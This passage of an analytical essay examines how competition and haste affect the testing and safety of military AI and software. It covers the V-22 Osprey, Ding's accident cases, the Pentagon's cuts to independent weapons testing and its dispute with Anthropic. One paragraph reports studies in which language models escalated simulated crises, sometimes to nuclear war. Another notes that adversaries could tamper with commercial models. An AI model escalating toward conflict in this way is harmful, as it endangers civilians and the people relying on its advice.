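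The other danger he describes is a race to field systems before fully testing them. Scharre's *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019) made the same point, arguing that countries had more to fear from this rush than from falling behind. His main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like either a helicopter or an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. After another fatal crash that December, the military grounded the aircraft for about 17 months, so the shortcuts probably saved little or no time.

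However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from concept to first deployment, so a slow bureaucracy can still rush the stage that matters for safety. Both cases show that armed forces will skip tests, but neither shows that competition between states was the cause.

Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would ruin a civilian company. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the US forces. A military failure may therefore interrupt adoption less than Cruise's crash did. But Scharre also sees pressure to be cautious, because commanders want weapons they can control, and military equipment often has to meet tougher standards than commercial equipment. He recommends that states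 invest in testing, tell rivals about their testing procedures and stop describing the competition as an arms race.

### Software and military accidents

The best historical evidence on how software causes military accidents suggests that a long development programme does not make a system safe. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines how the American military bought the software involved in three accidents and one successful operation.

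Researchers have mostly explained such accidents in two ways. According to *normal accidents* theory, some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Scholars of *high reliability organisations* reply that experienced and disciplined crews can prevent most of them. Ding thinks both groups start too late, because they study what happens after a system enters service.

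Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it try it near the end, when major changes are too expensive. In an iterative process, operators try early versions and programmers revise them.

| Case | What happened | How operators and designers worked together |
|---|---|---|
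| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | The navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours |
| Patriot air defence, 2003 | American missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people | The contractor left operators' feedback until development was nearly complete |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | A destroyer hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died | Designers did not consult the navy's own experts on how people use equipment |
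| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The US Air Force planned 2,627 flights to evacuate more than 120,000 people | Programmers revised the planning software with its users throughout |

The Vincennes's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from successive altitude readings during combat. An engineer with combat experience had asked for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his boss refused. Tests did not reveal how much the omission mattered, partly because crews could guess when and from which direction a simulated attack would come.

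#### The Patriot losses

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. About a week after that, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. These were three of the Patriot system's 12 engagements in the war.

The army knew from exercises that the Patriot often failed to recognise friendly aircraft, and crews had about a minute to overrule it. Tests had also shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody corrected this or covered it in the crews' training. More testing alone would not have prevented these deaths, because the army did not act on the results it had. The F/A-18 case was less predictable, because nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft had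 created false missile tracks.

A Patriot had failed in a different way during the 1991 Gulf War, when an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system's clock became less accurate the longer its computer ran. After about 100 hours, it was off by a third of a second, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists had written a correction but did not hurry to install it because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often.

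The Patriot cases give mixed support to the argument that reliability speeds adoption. Pilots became afraid to fly near the batteries, and the first victims were allies. But the army adjusted the software and displays and kept the system in service. Poland and Sweden, among others, ordered Patriots years later. When a weapon has few substitutes, a military can keep using it after failures that would lead an airline to change its supplier.

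#### Trust and haste

The McCain collision more clearly supports the claim that people avoid systems they distrust. Sailors had regularly disabled the ship's touch-screen steering and ignored warnings they found hard to read. In a later survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and the navy decided to bring back physical throttles.

The software used in Kabul performed poorly as the number of flights grew, but programmers and users fixed it within 12 hours. Ding considers this evidence that iterative development can make software safer. But this was a single 17-day operation, and an error in planning flights is easier to reverse than a missile launch. Ding also doubts that constant revision without fixed requirements suits nuclear command systems.

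None of the three accidents came from a hurried attempt to overtake a rival. The flaws had often existed for years. Ding's cases weaken the assumption that safety always requires delay, because operators can find some problems early, when they are easy to fix. But he chose three failures and one success, and did not compare accident rates across all waterfall and iterative systems. Some waterfall systems have presumably worked well, and some iterative ones may have failed.

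### Speed and testing at the Pentagon

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War ranks slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It also calls for operators to try AI in the field and give feedback within days so that programmers can keep improving it, an idea similar to Ding's. This feedback could expose confusing displays early, but it is less likely to expose rare failures, which may not appear until a system has made thousands of decisions.

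The strategy applies this approach to very different systems, from office assistants for the department's three million personnel to agents that help plan campaigns and carry out attacks. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Officials must track how fast projects deploy AI and how much people use it, but the strategy sets no similar measure for failures or near misses.

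Hegseth had already cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of weapons. In May 2025 he said some of its work was redundant and slowed the fielding of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, lists 89 civilian posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126.

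The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of staff cuts. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

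GAO also found that the reorganisation had simplified some procedures. DOT&E says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations. The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, so a programme missing from the list may still have been tested. But the cuts make it less likely that someone with no stake in a weapon's success will notice a fault. They are fairly strong evidence that the Pentagon gave up some safety for speed, but weaker evidence that it did so because of a rival, since Hegseth also wanted to save money.

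### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose models the department already used on classified networks, would accept this only with exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that today's models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

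In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work.

A supplier that insisted on limits lost a major customer while a competitor gained one, as would be expected if competition erodes safety. But OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon ended up with fewer limits. Much of the dispute was about who had the right to set the limits. The dispute also threatened to slow adoption, since the department would have to replace models its staff already knew.

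### Chinese views on trust and control

Chinese military experts also doubt that AI is ready for war. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their journal articles. Many authors worried about poor data, inadequate testing and networks that an enemy could attack, and some doubted that commanders could trust AI's output. Other Chinese writers are more eager, and Scharre notes that some expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

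Politics could push the Chinese military toward or away from adopting AI. The Communist Party insists on firm control of the armed forces, which is a reason to distrust machines that act unpredictably. But senior commanders who lack confidence in junior officers may prefer machines linked directly to headquarters. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government called for weapons to remain under human control but did not specify how much control.

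The journal articles are only indirect evidence of what China's forces do. Authors may stress weaknesses to win research funds, and the forces may field systems that scholars distrust. American beliefs about China are uncertain too. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI thought China and Russia were likely to field AI with less rigorous testing than the United States. If Chinese officers have the doubts that Bresnick found, the two countries may be closer to a coordination game than either realises. Each could be willing to test for longer but expect the other not to.

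### Whether lower standards harm the adopter

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that an armed force weakens itself by accepting less reliable AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their argument begins with *risk thresholds*, the levels above which someone must act to reduce a risk. Under a common engineering standard, safety systems held to the strictest requirements may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times they are needed. Engineers must show that each system meets this limit in its specific use.

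AI developers tend to test a model's general abilities and check whether it gives harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West object that good results on such tests are weak evidence that a model will identify targets correctly in a war. An armed force that relies on these tests may make serious mistakes in battle. It may also expose itself to attack, because military systems built on commercial models share some of those models' data and components, which an enemy could tamper with before the armed force receives the model.

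Errors can also build up when one AI system uses another's output. Suppose a force uses AI to transcribe an intercepted call, translate it, identify the speaker and locate him. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main wartime example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They cite reports that Israeli forces used AI to translate calls and suggest targets, although the models were less accurate in Arabic. They also describe a program that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, so it could miss children and anyone whose phone was off. Israel's military says that such systems only assist analysts, who make their own checks. If the criticism is right, Palestinian civilians were most at risk, so the example is stronger evidence that weak standards cause harm than that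 they harm the state using the AI. Israel may also have suffered diplomatic and strategic damage, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to AI.

In several studies, ordinary language models given a simulated international crisis often escalated it, in some cases to nuclear war. Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers such tests unrealistic because a responsible military would adapt a model before using it. In a counter-study, he and his colleagues found that telling a model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation made it significantly less aggressive. He warns that extreme scepticism could give an advantage to less scrupulous rivals.

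His result shows that the original studies exaggerated the danger from a well-configured system. It also shows that a few words can change a model's advice about war, which is a concern if an officer words a question badly in a crisis. It does not address Khlaaf and Myers West's points about target identification or tampering. The two sides partly agree on what to do next. Panter wants independent experts inside the department to check suppliers' claims, and he wants the department to introduce AI in stages so that it can assess each one. The cuts at DOT&E moved the Pentagon away from independent checks of this kind.

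### What secrecy hides

Nobody outside government can reliably compare how safely different armed forces use AI. Companies keep details of their models secret, and armed forces classify their use of these models. Even the published American strategy has classified annexes. To compare accident rates, researchers would need to know how many accidents each force had and how much it used its systems, and most forces publish neither.

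Openness about accidents can also make a careful force look worse than one that never publishes an investigation. Ding could study American accidents because he had access to official documents and to people who had built the systems. He says that practical limits of this kind kept him from including other countries. Even American investigations leave gaps. The navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes never mentioned RCA, which built the ship's combat system, and the officers who run such inquiries often avoid blaming senior procurement officials.

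Secrecy also prevents one armed force's caution from reassuring another. Governments could publish their testing procedures without revealing the results, but rivals would still have to trust that the governments had followed them.
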